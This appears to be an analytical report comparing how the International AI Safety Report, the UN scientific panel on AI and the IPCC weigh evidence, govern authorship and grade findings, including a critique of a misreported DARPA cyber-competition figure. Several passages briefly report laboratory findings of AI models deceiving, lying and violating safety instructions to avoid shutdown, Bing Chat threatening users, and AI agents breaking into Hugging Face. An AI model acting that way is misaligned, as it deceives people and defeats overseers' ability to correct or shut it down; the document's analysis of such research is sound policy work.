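| Theoretical analysis | Early predictions of damage to the ozone layer | Where to look for a harm that nobody has observed | Whether the harm is already happening, and how serious it is |

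Models are most useful where there are no data, but they are also hardest to check there. In the dioxin study, tumours increased at the two higher doses, but rats given the lowest dose did not differ significantly from those given none. One model assumes that dioxin has no effect below some threshold. Another extends a line from the higher doses down to zero, so that every dose carries some risk. Douglas explains that both were plausible readings of the same results, but only the first would allow a regulator to declare a safe dose. AI forecasters also have to extrapolate beyond their data. The OECD's four scenarios range from stagnation to faster progress, and they may not be equally likely.

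A laboratory study can refute a claim that something never happens. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI systems in laboratories have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. One sound experiment is enough to show that this is possible, but more laboratory experiments wouldn't show how often it would happen in an office, where the instructions and opportunities would be different. Persuasion experiments have the same limitation, because participants generally read what the researchers give them, while people at home can scroll past it. Bengio and colleagues therefore add that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not widespread.

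Readers can make these allowances only if a report says every time that the evidence came from a laboratory. The UN Panel does so in its summary. But the body of its report says that deception by AI models is "increasingly observed in practice", and soon afterwards cites models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down" without mentioning a laboratory. A reader could easily think customers had seen this happen.

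Scientists can use theory to warn of a risk before there is anything to measure. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on early research into global warming and the ozone hole, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it. The predictions led people to check. A theory that nobody follows up is a much weaker reason to include a risk in an assessment, especially if the theory is years old and someone could easily have tested it.

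Evidence can also improve quickly. The Safety Report covered loss of control in February 2026, months before the Hugging Face incident. If it had covered only risks that had already caused real incidents, governments would have had less information to help them understand that one.

### Two positions on evidence and AI policy

Researchers disagree about what governments should do while the evidence is weak, and their answers affect assessors. Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who disagree on this, were both in the writing group for the 2026 Safety Report.

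Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that acts only on evidence will systematically neglect some problems. One cause is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users, and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Another cause is researchers' own priorities. Abeba Birhane and colleagues analysed 100 influential machine-learning papers and found that values related to performance were far more common than user rights or ethical principles. Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

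Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they say it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because model registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection all produce evidence.

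The original regulator's figures support them. The testing rule wasn't worth its cost, but the study was worth 3. If a reporting rule cost 1 and produced the same information as the study, the regulator should adopt it immediately, precisely because the evidence is weak, but it should not adopt a rule that cost 5. Casper and colleagues plausibly consider the burden of registration negligible. Independent risk assessments would cost more, although Casper and colleagues note that the largest developers have already promised to carry out risk assessments.

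In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and 16 co-authors argue that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of risk. Casper and colleagues call the article's proposed milestones too vague to use, and they object that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to industry.

In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors set out the position in more detail, and this time listed outside roles at companies such as World Labs and Databricks. They too warn that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries misused uncertainty. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require major companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and give legal protection to independent researchers. Most of this is process regulation, so the two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest.

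An assessor who followed Casper and colleagues would include a severe risk despite weak evidence and explain why the evidence was weak, for example because only companies had the data or because nobody had looked. This could go too far, because if an assessor can attribute every gap to industry secrecy, missing evidence will never count against a risk. Stating what researchers should have found by now if the risk were real could help prevent this.

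Bommasani and colleagues want assessors to focus on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. They separate harms that are already happening, such as scams, from those with only partial evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks, and treat experts' disagreement about the latter as a reason to produce more evidence. They also favour "if-then" plans, in which governments agree in advance how they will respond if certain evidence appears. People who disagree about whether it will appear can still agree on the plan. The marginal-risk test works well for misuse, but it is harder to apply to loss of control, because existing technology provides no baseline for the risk of a system trying to avoid being shut down.

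An assessor could combine the two approaches in an entry on biological weapons. The assessor would report that developers' tests had not ruled out that AI could meaningfully help novices, compare that help with what a novice could find through a search engine, and explain which test results the companies had kept private. The entry could also cover checks by suppliers of biological materials, which could stop an attacker whether or not AI had helped.

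## Who chooses the findings and who reviews the choice

When an assessor decides to include a severe but poorly documented risk, colleagues and reviewers still check the passage. Some can require changes, while others can only suggest them. Experts have the final say at the Safety Report and the UN Panel, but they share it with governments at the IPCC.

### Bengio's authority over the Safety Report

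The Safety Report's rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short public set of principles and procedures. The chair makes the final decisions on the scope, who joins the writing group, and the content, including the wording. Governments nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who should meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts. If the members can't agree, the chair decides, and those who still object may have their views noted.

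These rules covered the interim edition and the first full edition, and the government planned to review them before any later edition. In July 2025, when the second full edition was in preparation, the 2024 document was still on the web page for Bengio's report.

For the 2026 edition, Bengio worked with two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and three chapter leads. Under them were four core writers and a writing group of 24, mostly from universities, research institutes and think tanks. Outside specialists read their early drafts. The combined draft then went to 24 senior advisers, the Expert Advisory Panel, about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, all of which Bengio and colleagues list. All of these readers, including a nominee of the Chinese government, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a reviewer at OpenAI, could formally only suggest changes.

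Bengio and colleagues say that the writers, led by the chair, jointly had full discretion. If the chair and the writers disagreed, the chair's decision would stand under the 2024 rules.

Governments also have informal influence over the report, because civil servants help to carry out changes even though they cannot order them. The British government's AI Security Institute supplied nine of the 14 members of the 2026 edition's secretariat. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the chair on whom to recruit, coordinates edits after the advisory panel has commented, and suggests how to make the report suitable for officials.

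Nominees of the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration have reviewed the report rather than written it, although a UK government press release promised that those countries would "all have a hand in its writing". More than half of the 31 people on Bengio's advisory panel in July 2025 worked for governments or international organisations, and their other task was to promote the findings in their own countries. This gives Bengio, as chair, a practical reason to take their comments seriously, since officials who feel ignored are unlikely to promote the report.

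Five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition also employed people who had written it or advised on it. One was SaferAI, where the chapter lead Malcolm Murray works. Different staff may have done the reviewing, but the review was less independent than the number of organisations suggests.

### How the UN Panel chose its members and wrote its report

Governments disagreed about how much control to keep over the UN Panel. Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that developing countries wanted a way for governments to guide the panel's administration and a greater role in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a compromise draft from May 2025, under which a committee of 20 would have appointed the panel's members.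 Member states would have nominated half of the committee, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the rest.

Under the UN General Assembly's final resolution, the Secretary-General proposes all 40 members and the Assembly appoints them. The Secretary-General has to weigh expertise, discipline, geography and gender, consider nominations from governments, and choose no more than two people with the same nationality or employer. UN employees can't serve. The first list had 19 women and 21 men, including two members each from the United States and China.

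The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says it had "full discretion" over the content of its preliminary report. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the UN doesn't review or approve their findings. Three staff from the United Nations University helped edit and draft the report during the three months the members spent on it. To protect the Panel's independence, these staff reported to the Panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. Nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union.

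It is less clear who can insist on a change within the Panel. Governments couldn't agree on detailed working rules, so they adopted a vague resolution. According to the UN's record of the meeting at which the Assembly appointed the members, Britain's representative urged them to decide how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. The July report represents a "broad consensus", but Tucker and colleagues object in Tech Policy Press that it should have explained how members settle the content when they have no consensus. Readers can't tell how many objections it would have taken to remove a sentence.

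### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

At the IPCC, governments help set the scope of each report. Governments and other organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of experts selects them, considering their subject, region, gender and institution. After several rounds of review, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that scientists can veto any change that doesn't reflect the scientific consensus.

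| | Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The chair | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | Governments and other organisations nominate them and a bureau selects them |
| Who can insist on a change | The chair | The members, by broad consensus | Governments, in the summary, subject to the scientists' veto |
| Who can only advise | Government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | Any outside experts the members consult | Expert reviewers |
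| What governments approve | Nothing | The list of members | The summary, line by line |

Government approval can remove findings that nobody has refuted. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the IPCC's 2014 report, complained that governments had cut almost 75% of the text on that subject from the summary. Any passage that made even one government uncomfortable had to be cut, though the full chapter kept the material. The scientists' veto protects better against false sentences than against the loss of true ones, because the text left after a cut may still be accurate.

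When many governments must approve a summary, they can make it much blander even if each one rarely objects. Suppose the UN Panel needed the approval of all 193 member states, and each had a 1% chance of objecting to any given sentence. If they decided independently, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.99¹⁹³, or about 86%. In practice, governments have similar interests, so their objections would often fall on the same sentences, and delegates could reword many of those.

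There are good reasons to accept some of this, because it gives the IPCC an advantage that neither AI assessment has. Governments that have endorsed the IPCC's summary are not supposed to reopen its content in the climate negotiations, and they will find it awkward to dismiss a sentence they recently approved in public.

Seeking agreement can also skew an assessment, even among scientists. Bommasani reports a criticism that the IPCC has favoured expected outcomes with numerical estimates, because experts can agree on those, and has played down more extreme possibilities. This would be a serious problem for an AI assessment, since experts disagree most about the extreme risks. Under IPCC rules, scientists would have to find common ground on a passage about loss of control, and the passage would also have to get past objections from any government that wanted its own companies to develop AI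 faster.

The *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*, a proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), would let an advisory council amend the experts' wording if two thirds of its members agreed to each change. The council would approve the final report by the same majority if it couldn't reach consensus. If all 193 states had a vote, an amendment would need 129 of them, so a single government could no longer delete a finding, but a large bloc could. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, has 134 members, enough to amend any sentence if they all voted together.

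### Interests that expert discretion leaves in place

Expert discretion protects a report from government influence, but not from the authors' own views of what matters. People tend to think their own subject is important, and they know its literature best. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, was in the writing group for the 2026 Safety Report, and Epoch AI supplied many of the report's sources on capabilities. This doesn't show favouritism, because Epoch AI publishes much of the public data on trends in computing power and AI performance, and another team might have cited it just as often. Readers would still have more reason to trust those choices if they knew that somebody else had checked them.

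Bengio appointed people who disagree with one another, including the sceptics Arvind Narayanan, as a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, as a writer. But no one in the writing group was listed as working for a trade union, a school or a hospital. The 40-member UN Panel has a wider mix of disciplines, though almost any group that size will have gaps.

Discretion also lets a panel publish quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief on the Hugging Face breach within months of the incident, as an "advance unedited version". It could hardly have done so if governments had negotiated every line. But Oweke warns that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, so they depend more on the members' own judgement, which outsiders have had less chance to correct.

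### Conflicts of interest

Candidates for the UN Panel have to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members have to keep those disclosures up to date. The General Assembly didn't say when a member should step aside, or require anyone to publish the disclosures. An employee of an AI company could therefore disclose the job and still help write a passage about the company's model. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, Ukraine's representative raised a different conflict of interest, saying that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

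Donors are another possible source of influence. The Panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, for money and other help. The resolution requires voluntary contributions to be public, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the report gives no amounts. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed AI companies the Panel assesses. Such ties don't prove that anyone changed a finding. Readers could judge the risk better if the Panel published the amounts and its members' declarations, and recorded who had stayed out of which discussions.

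The members are unpaid. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that this may make it harder to recruit experts in the global South whose institutions are short of resources. Unpaid membership may also favour people whose employers can spare them for dozens of meetings, which large companies can do more easily than most universities.

The Safety Report's 2024 principles include a commitment to transparency about contributors' interests. Bengio noted in the interim edition that Pascale Fung and Paul Christiano had been senior advisers before Fung took a role at Meta and Christiano joined the American government's AI safety institute. The lists of contributors otherwise give little beyond each person's workplace, and don't mention shares, grants or consulting work. Contributors can also have non-financial interests. Bengio leads LawZero, a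 non-profit that works on safer AI, and someone who has devoted a career to a risk may find it hard to conclude that the risk is small.

The role of companies has grown. Bengio thanked five British organisations for feedback on the interim edition, none of them companies, though industry was still represented on the advisory panel by Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, whom Japan had nominated. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

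There is a good case for asking developers to review the draft, because they know how they ran their tests and can correct mistakes about their models that no outsider would notice. But they also have money at stake, and a policy team with two weeks can argue over wording far more than a university researcher with one free evening. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments together with the authors' replies. If Bengio's team did the same, readers could see whether a company had asked for softer wording and whether the writers had agreed.

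The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* describes a stricter option. The main experts would have no direct ties to industry or government, and companies would give their views through a separate council. But each working group could include up to three specialists with industry ties. These rules would have excluded the UN Panel's members from technology companies while keeping some of their knowledge available.

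### The United States

The United States had a nominee from its Department of Commerce on the Safety Report's advisory panel in 2024 and another in July 2025. It has none in the 2026 edition, whose panel lists 29 countries instead of 30. Bengio has said the American government commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The government's reasons for declining are unclear.

In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the 40 members of the UN Panel. Its representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" important technologies. The General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine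 abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to the Inquirer.

The Panel has no power to regulate, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about influence than as a description of what the Panel does. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still sit on the Panel because members serve in a personal capacity.

The Safety Report probably lost little expertise from the American absence, since many of its writers work at American universities and the largest American AI companies reviewed it. But it lost an official whose job was to promote the findings in Washington. One advantage of letting experts decide is that Bengio could publish without American approval. Under line-by-line approval, the United States, which has the most powerful AI industry, could have delayed the summary or bargained for weaker wording. But the United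 States can dismiss this report more easily than one it had approved.

### Whether two reports are two pieces of evidence

The Safety Report and the UN Panel share several people, so their agreement is less independent than an official may assume. Besides Bengio, at least four members of the UN Panel have contributed to the Safety Report. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers, Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee, and Hoda Heidari helped write the first two editions. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, is also the UN's nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel.

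The groups also share sources, such as GDPval and METR's research on the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The UN Panel cites the Safety Report for some of its central claims.

Suppose an official thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each assessment endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. After one endorsement, the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. A second, independent endorsement raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If the second assessment copies the first, the probability stays at 80%.

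The real case lies between these two. Suppose the second group repeats the first group's verdict half the time and otherwise judges for itself. The probability that both groups endorse a claim is then 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72 if the claim is true, and 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12 if it is false. When both endorse a claim, it is true with probability 0.72/0.84, or 86%. The second report adds some evidence, but less than half as much as an independent one would.

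How much the groups depend on each other varies by subject. If METR's measurements were badly wrong, both reports could be wrong about the length of tasks AI can complete, even though different people wrote them. The UN Panel's findings on machine translation into Tigrinya, by contrast, come from specialist studies of healthcare and language. An official can judge how much the reports' agreement on a claim means by comparing the references each gives for it. The overlap in people matters less than the overlap in studies, because 35 of the Panel's 40 members are not listed as contributors to the Safety Report and could have objected to its conclusions.

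Sharing a leader also has some advantages, since Bengio knows what each group is planning and can steer one away from work the other has done. But if governments want the second report to serve as a check on the first, it would be better for the groups to have different leaders and a rule against citing each other's summaries in place of the original research.

### The proposal to use the NeurIPS conference

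In October 2025 Bommasani suggested another way to find out what experts think, through NeurIPS, the leading annual conference on AI research. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers the following year. Bommasani argues that good policy depends on producing evidence, combining it, and forming a scientific consensus about it. Bommasani considers the Safety Report the best existing attempt to combine the evidence, but argues that it shouldn't take on consensus as well because it already takes over a hundred people many months, and that the international AI summits are too political for the job. Bommasani wrote the paper before the UN Panel existed, and says in a footnote that the Panel's exact function was still unclear.

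The plan starts with small trials. NeurIPS could set up a working group that meets throughout the year, invite papers that try to resolve disagreements, and hold debates, surveying researchers before and after. The surveys would measure how many researchers agree, which neither assessment does. A phrase like "broad consensus" could mean that 55% of experts agree or that 95% do. The second survey would also show whether the debates had changed anyone's mind.

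Bommasani proposes to begin with technical questions, such as which tests of AI models are reliable enough to use in regulation and how to decide which models a law should cover. The Biden administration required developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some researchers support such thresholds, some consider computing power a poor proxy for risk, and others would use it only alongside more direct measures of risk. NeurIPS attendees are well qualified to discuss this, but they would be less help on child safety or the labour market, where the UN Panel's mix of disciplines is more useful.

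Bommasani considers the objections that policy isn't the conference's business and that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani replies to the second that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before the IPCC, and that people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it. This reply is persuasive for questions about testing, but less so for forecasts of what AI will do in ten years, because better measurements of today's models may not reduce disagreement much.

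Industry influence is the harder problem. Companies employ many NeurIPS attendees, help to lead the conference and fund much of it. Bommasani thinks the organisers can manage this much as they handle conflicts of interest in paper review. But those rules mainly stop people from judging their colleagues' work, whereas in a survey, employees of the affected companies can shift the overall result. Suppose 30% of respondents work for companies that a proposed threshold would regulate, and 20% of them support it, compared with 60% of everyone else. Total support is then 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48%, so the threshold would fall short of a majority even though most independent researchers favoured it. The organisers could address this fairly easily by publishing company employees' answers separately.

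## How findings are graded and shortened for policymakers

When a minister reads that AI "may" cause some harm, the authors could mean that the harm is barely possible or that they fully expect it. IPCC authors reduce this ambiguity with confidence language, a set of fixed terms for how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree. The two groups that assess AI mostly use ordinary English.

### The IPCC's confidence language

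*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines one scale for confidence and another for likelihood. In the previous assessment, the IPCC's working groups applied such terms inconsistently, and the group on cutting emissions used no numerical scale.

Authors grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and separately grade agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two grades into a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. More evidence and more agreement should mean more confidence, but there is no formula for combining the grades, so two teams could reach different levels from the same ones. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only those two grades. They should present findings with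 low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and explain why.

Likelihood words stand for probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely", and authors should choose the more informative term. They should give a probability only if their confidence is high or very high. Confidence is separate from probability, so a statistician can have very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

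Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to grade causes and effects separately. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that AI agents will learn to run a company's accounts, and a 0.7 probability that fraud will rise if they do. Each step is "likely", but the probability of both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, or "about as likely as not". If an editor cut the first step to save space, readers would think the rise in fraud was likely, when its chance is about even. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI keeps the condition when it writes that, if the current rate of improvement continues, agents will soon complete programming tasks that take people days or weeks. But its summary doesn't indicate how likely the rate is to continue.

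Likelihood terms don't work perfectly even for climate science. There is evidence that readers interpret the same term differently depending on how serious the outcome would be. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore prefer authors to give the numbers themselves when they have enough information.

### A claim about phishing in IPCC terms

In a table on cyberattacks in the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues use "likely" and "very likely" without giving percentages. They write that AI systems are "very likely to have contributed" to the recent rise in phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords or sending money) and deepfakes. Their reasons are that such attacks are clearly within AI's capabilities and that several sources report attackers using AI for them.

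On the IPCC's scale, "very likely" would mean a probability of at least 90%, backed by high confidence. But later in the same section, the team warns that the incident reports and threat intelligence behind the table "rarely allow for confident attribution", because the trends may have other causes. Both statements can be true. AI has almost certainly helped some fraudsters, but nobody knows how much of the rise it explains. When the direction of an effect is clear but its size is not, Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend a level of confidence instead of a probability. The sentence might then become:

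*AI has contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes (high confidence). The size of its contribution is poorly known (limited evidence, medium agreement).*

These grades are only illustrative, since the writers would have to set the real ones. The new version's main benefit is that it separates two claims a government would use differently. The first is a reason to warn the public, and the second is what a ministry needs when deciding how much of its fraud budget to spend on AI. Grading would also have made the writers check whether their sources were independent of one another. Three of the four sources they quote on phishing and deepfakes have the asterisk that marks work by AI companies.

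The rewritten version omits the two reasons. IPCC authors would put them in a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind a finding. This suits specialists, but a minister may find a stated reason more useful than a grade in brackets.

Vague wording is more of a problem in the UN report. In its summary, the Panel writes that AI agents "may lead to significant economic and scientific benefits" and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A reader can't tell whether the Panel considers these outcomes equally probable, or whether it puts either at 1% or 60%. Nobody could give a well-founded percentage for the catastrophe, but the Panel could have used IPCC terms that don't require one, such as "limited evidence, low agreement". Three months was too short to grade every sentence, but grading the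 main findings in a three-page summary seems manageable.

Bengio wrote in 2024 that the next Safety Report should sometimes be more explicit about how compelling particular studies were. The 2026 edition does this in places. For example, it explains that a test can overstate a model's hacking ability if the model saw the questions in training, or understate it if the testers fail to draw out what the model can do.

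### Consensus, majority views and recorded dissent

Readers can't tell from the IPCC's grade for agreement how many experts agree. On a panel of 40, a majority view needs only 21 supporters. Consensus usually means nobody objects strongly enough to block a text, so some members may have accepted a sentence they doubt. Authors can also record a disagreement, ideally with the objectors' names and reasons.

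Under the UK government's 2024 rules for the Safety Report, writers should explain where and why experts in the field disagree. Objections to the report itself can go in footnotes or an appendix, but only if they come from the Expert Advisory Panel, not from the writers or the senior advisers.

Bengio included a section called "Differing views" in the interim edition, with two notes from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, whom Ireland had nominated. In the first, Seoighe called the general tone "excessively negative" and argued that readers might conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report. In the second, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects information, education and democracy, and to cover regulatory approaches as well as technical solutions. Seoighe also asked for a discussion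 of human-rights assessments, which organisations can carry out before they develop or deploy an AI system, and called their absence "a significant omission".

The complaint about tone is hard to check because the note doesn't identify any passages. Some gloom was unavoidable in a report on risks that didn't fully assess benefits, and Bengio did write that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable". The request for regulatory approaches went beyond the edition's scope, which covered only technical ways to reduce risk. The point about rights is stronger, because rights assessments are a way of finding risks before they cause harm.

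Ireland's feedback seems to have influenced the report. Seoighe told Silicon Republic in *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025) that Ireland had objected to the treatment of human rights in earlier drafts and that the team had addressed this in later ones. Susan Leavy, one of the Irish experts Seoighe had connected to the project, became a senior adviser. By then, Seoighe described the report's purpose as identifying what could go wrong.

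Neither full edition lists a section on differing views in its table of contents. That doesn't prove that everyone agreed, because the rules allow footnotes, and in July 2025 the web page for Bengio's report still mentioned the option of noting dissent. Bengio and the other contributors wrote in the 2025 edition that they continued to disagree on "several questions, minor and major", but in 2026 they acknowledged only that they "differ on some points". They still report disagreements in the field, such as the one between economists who expect new jobs to offset losses and those who expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages.

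The UN Panel uses a looser standard, "broad consensus", under which no member has to endorse every point. The members describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". This standard is reasonable for 40 people from many disciplines who had three months to finish a report. An economist on the Panel may have no opinion on virology, and requiring unanimity would have given each member a veto.

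The disclaimer applies equally to every sentence, so a reader can't tell whether members' objections are spread across the report or concentrated on a few claims. Suppose the report makes 100 claims and the members have 200 objections in total. Each claim might have two objectors, which would hardly matter, or ten claims might each have 20 objectors, which is half the Panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had suggested including notes of dissenting opinions, but the Panel's table of contents has no section for them.

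Others have since described the agreement in stronger terms. A commentary from Fudan University praises the experts for reaching "a high degree of scientific consensus" on several core issues. In a United Nations announcement of the launch, Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, called the report's findings "independently verified". The Panel's members had judged other people's research without repeating it, so "independently reviewed" would have been more accurate.

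### Whether seeking consensus hides extreme views

Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They pointed to studies showing that some effects of warming were worse than the IPCC had predicted, and suggested that scientific norms such as restraint and moderation make researchers wary of alarming results.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. They also encourage authors to describe unlikely but severe outcomes, because risk depends on both probability and consequences.

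Leaving out extreme estimates can change a decision. Suppose eight of ten experts put the probability of a $100 million accident at 1%, and the other two put it at 30%. The median is 1%, and a group looking for common ground might well write that the risk is very low. The average, which gives each expert equal weight, is (8 × 1% + 2 × 30%)/10 = 6.8%. The government that could adopt the testing rule for $4 million should do so at any probability above 4%, so it would adopt the rule if it relied on the average but not if it relied on the median.

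Some evidence suggests that AI experts also underestimate change. In a note added to the 2025 Safety Report, Bengio wrote that OpenAI's o3 model had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. But one surprise doesn't establish a bias, since people remember surprises better than forecasts of progress that never came. The 2026 edition stated that AI systems couldn't yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and that summer agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The writers may have judged the evidence available in December 2025 correctly, so this example mainly shows how quickly a finding can go out of date.

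Other evidence suggests that the claim about climate science only partly applies to AI. Seoighe thought the interim report was too dramatic, and both AI assessments give severe risks a prominent place. Climate researchers can also compare old projections with later measurements, but there is no record of AI catastrophes that could be used to check whether experts were too calm. In AI assessments, the need for agreement seems more likely to make the description of a severe risk vague than to remove it, because experts who put the probability at 1% and at 30% can all sign a sentence with "may" in it.

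### How seven AI systems became one agent

The executive summary of the 2026 Safety Report contains few figures from individual studies. One is that in a competition "an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software". DARPA, the American defence research agency, held this competition, the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in well-known open-source programs, and seven teams entered systems that worked without human help for about 143 hours to find and repair them.

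Andrew Carney, who managed the competition, presented the results at the award ceremony. The slides in Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* give 77% (54 of 70 flaws) as an aggregate result, meaning that the seven systems found 54 between them. In a correction to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the organisers reduced the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, which raises the share to 86%. The correction is undated, so it may not have been available when the Safety Report was written, but the slides labelled the result "aggregate" from the start.

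| Where the figure appears | Who found the flaws | Share found | Which flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carney's slides | Seven systems together | 77% | Planted by the organisers |
| DARPA's corrected results | Seven systems together | 86% | Planted by the organisers |
| Safety Report, main text | One AI system | 77% | Planted by the organisers |
| Safety Report, box of key information | One AI agent, in the top 5% of over 400 teams | 77% | In real software |
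| Safety Report, executive summary | One AI agent | 77% | Present in real software |

The chapter already contained the most serious error, replacing seven systems with one. Neither DARPA's announcement nor Carney's slides include a total for any single system. *SoK*, a study of the competition (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), reports that the winning system wasn't available for any of the challenges based on POI, a Java project with seven planted flaws. Unless every other team also missed all seven, the winner found fewer than 54.

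The box added a second error. It placed the agent in the top 5% of over 400 "mostly human" teams, but only 42 teams competed in the AI Cyber Challenge, and all seven finalists were fully automated. The ranking presumably comes from a different contest. The executive summary drops the ranking, but it also drops the fact that the organisers planted the flaws. That omission matters because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so researchers can calculate the percentage found only for flaws they already know about.

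The summary also omits the conditions that made the task easier. The systems had the programs' source code and ready-made entry points for testing them, and each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. Bengio's team warns in the chapter that results from tests with source code don't reliably transfer to cases where attackers can't see the code.

Zhang and colleagues also tried an ordinary fuzzer, a program that uses no language model and feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones make it crash. Under ideal conditions, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws: 30 of the 40 in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The competitors' systems found 22 flaws the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java. These 22 are better evidence of what AI added than either the 77% or the 86% figure. The study came out after the Safety Report's cut-off date, so Bengio's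 team couldn't have used it.

The mistakes spread as others summarized the report. A press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), kept only the claim about the top 5%. An article for cybersecurity and legal professionals, ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats* (2026), combined the box with the chapter and wrongly described DARPA's competition as having 400 mostly human teams.

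The general message, that AI systems are good at finding vulnerabilities, is still correct, and the corrected percentage is even higher. But an official could easily conclude that a criminal with one AI agent can find three quarters of the flaws in any program. Lack of space doesn't excuse the error, because "In one competition, seven AI systems together found 86% of the flaws planted in real software" is only one word longer than the original.

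### What readers of the summaries miss

Neither executive summary has references. The Safety Report's summary therefore also lacks the asterisks that mark AI companies' work, and a reader who doubts the 77% figure has to search the chapter for its source. Printing a section number after each claim would solve most of these problems.

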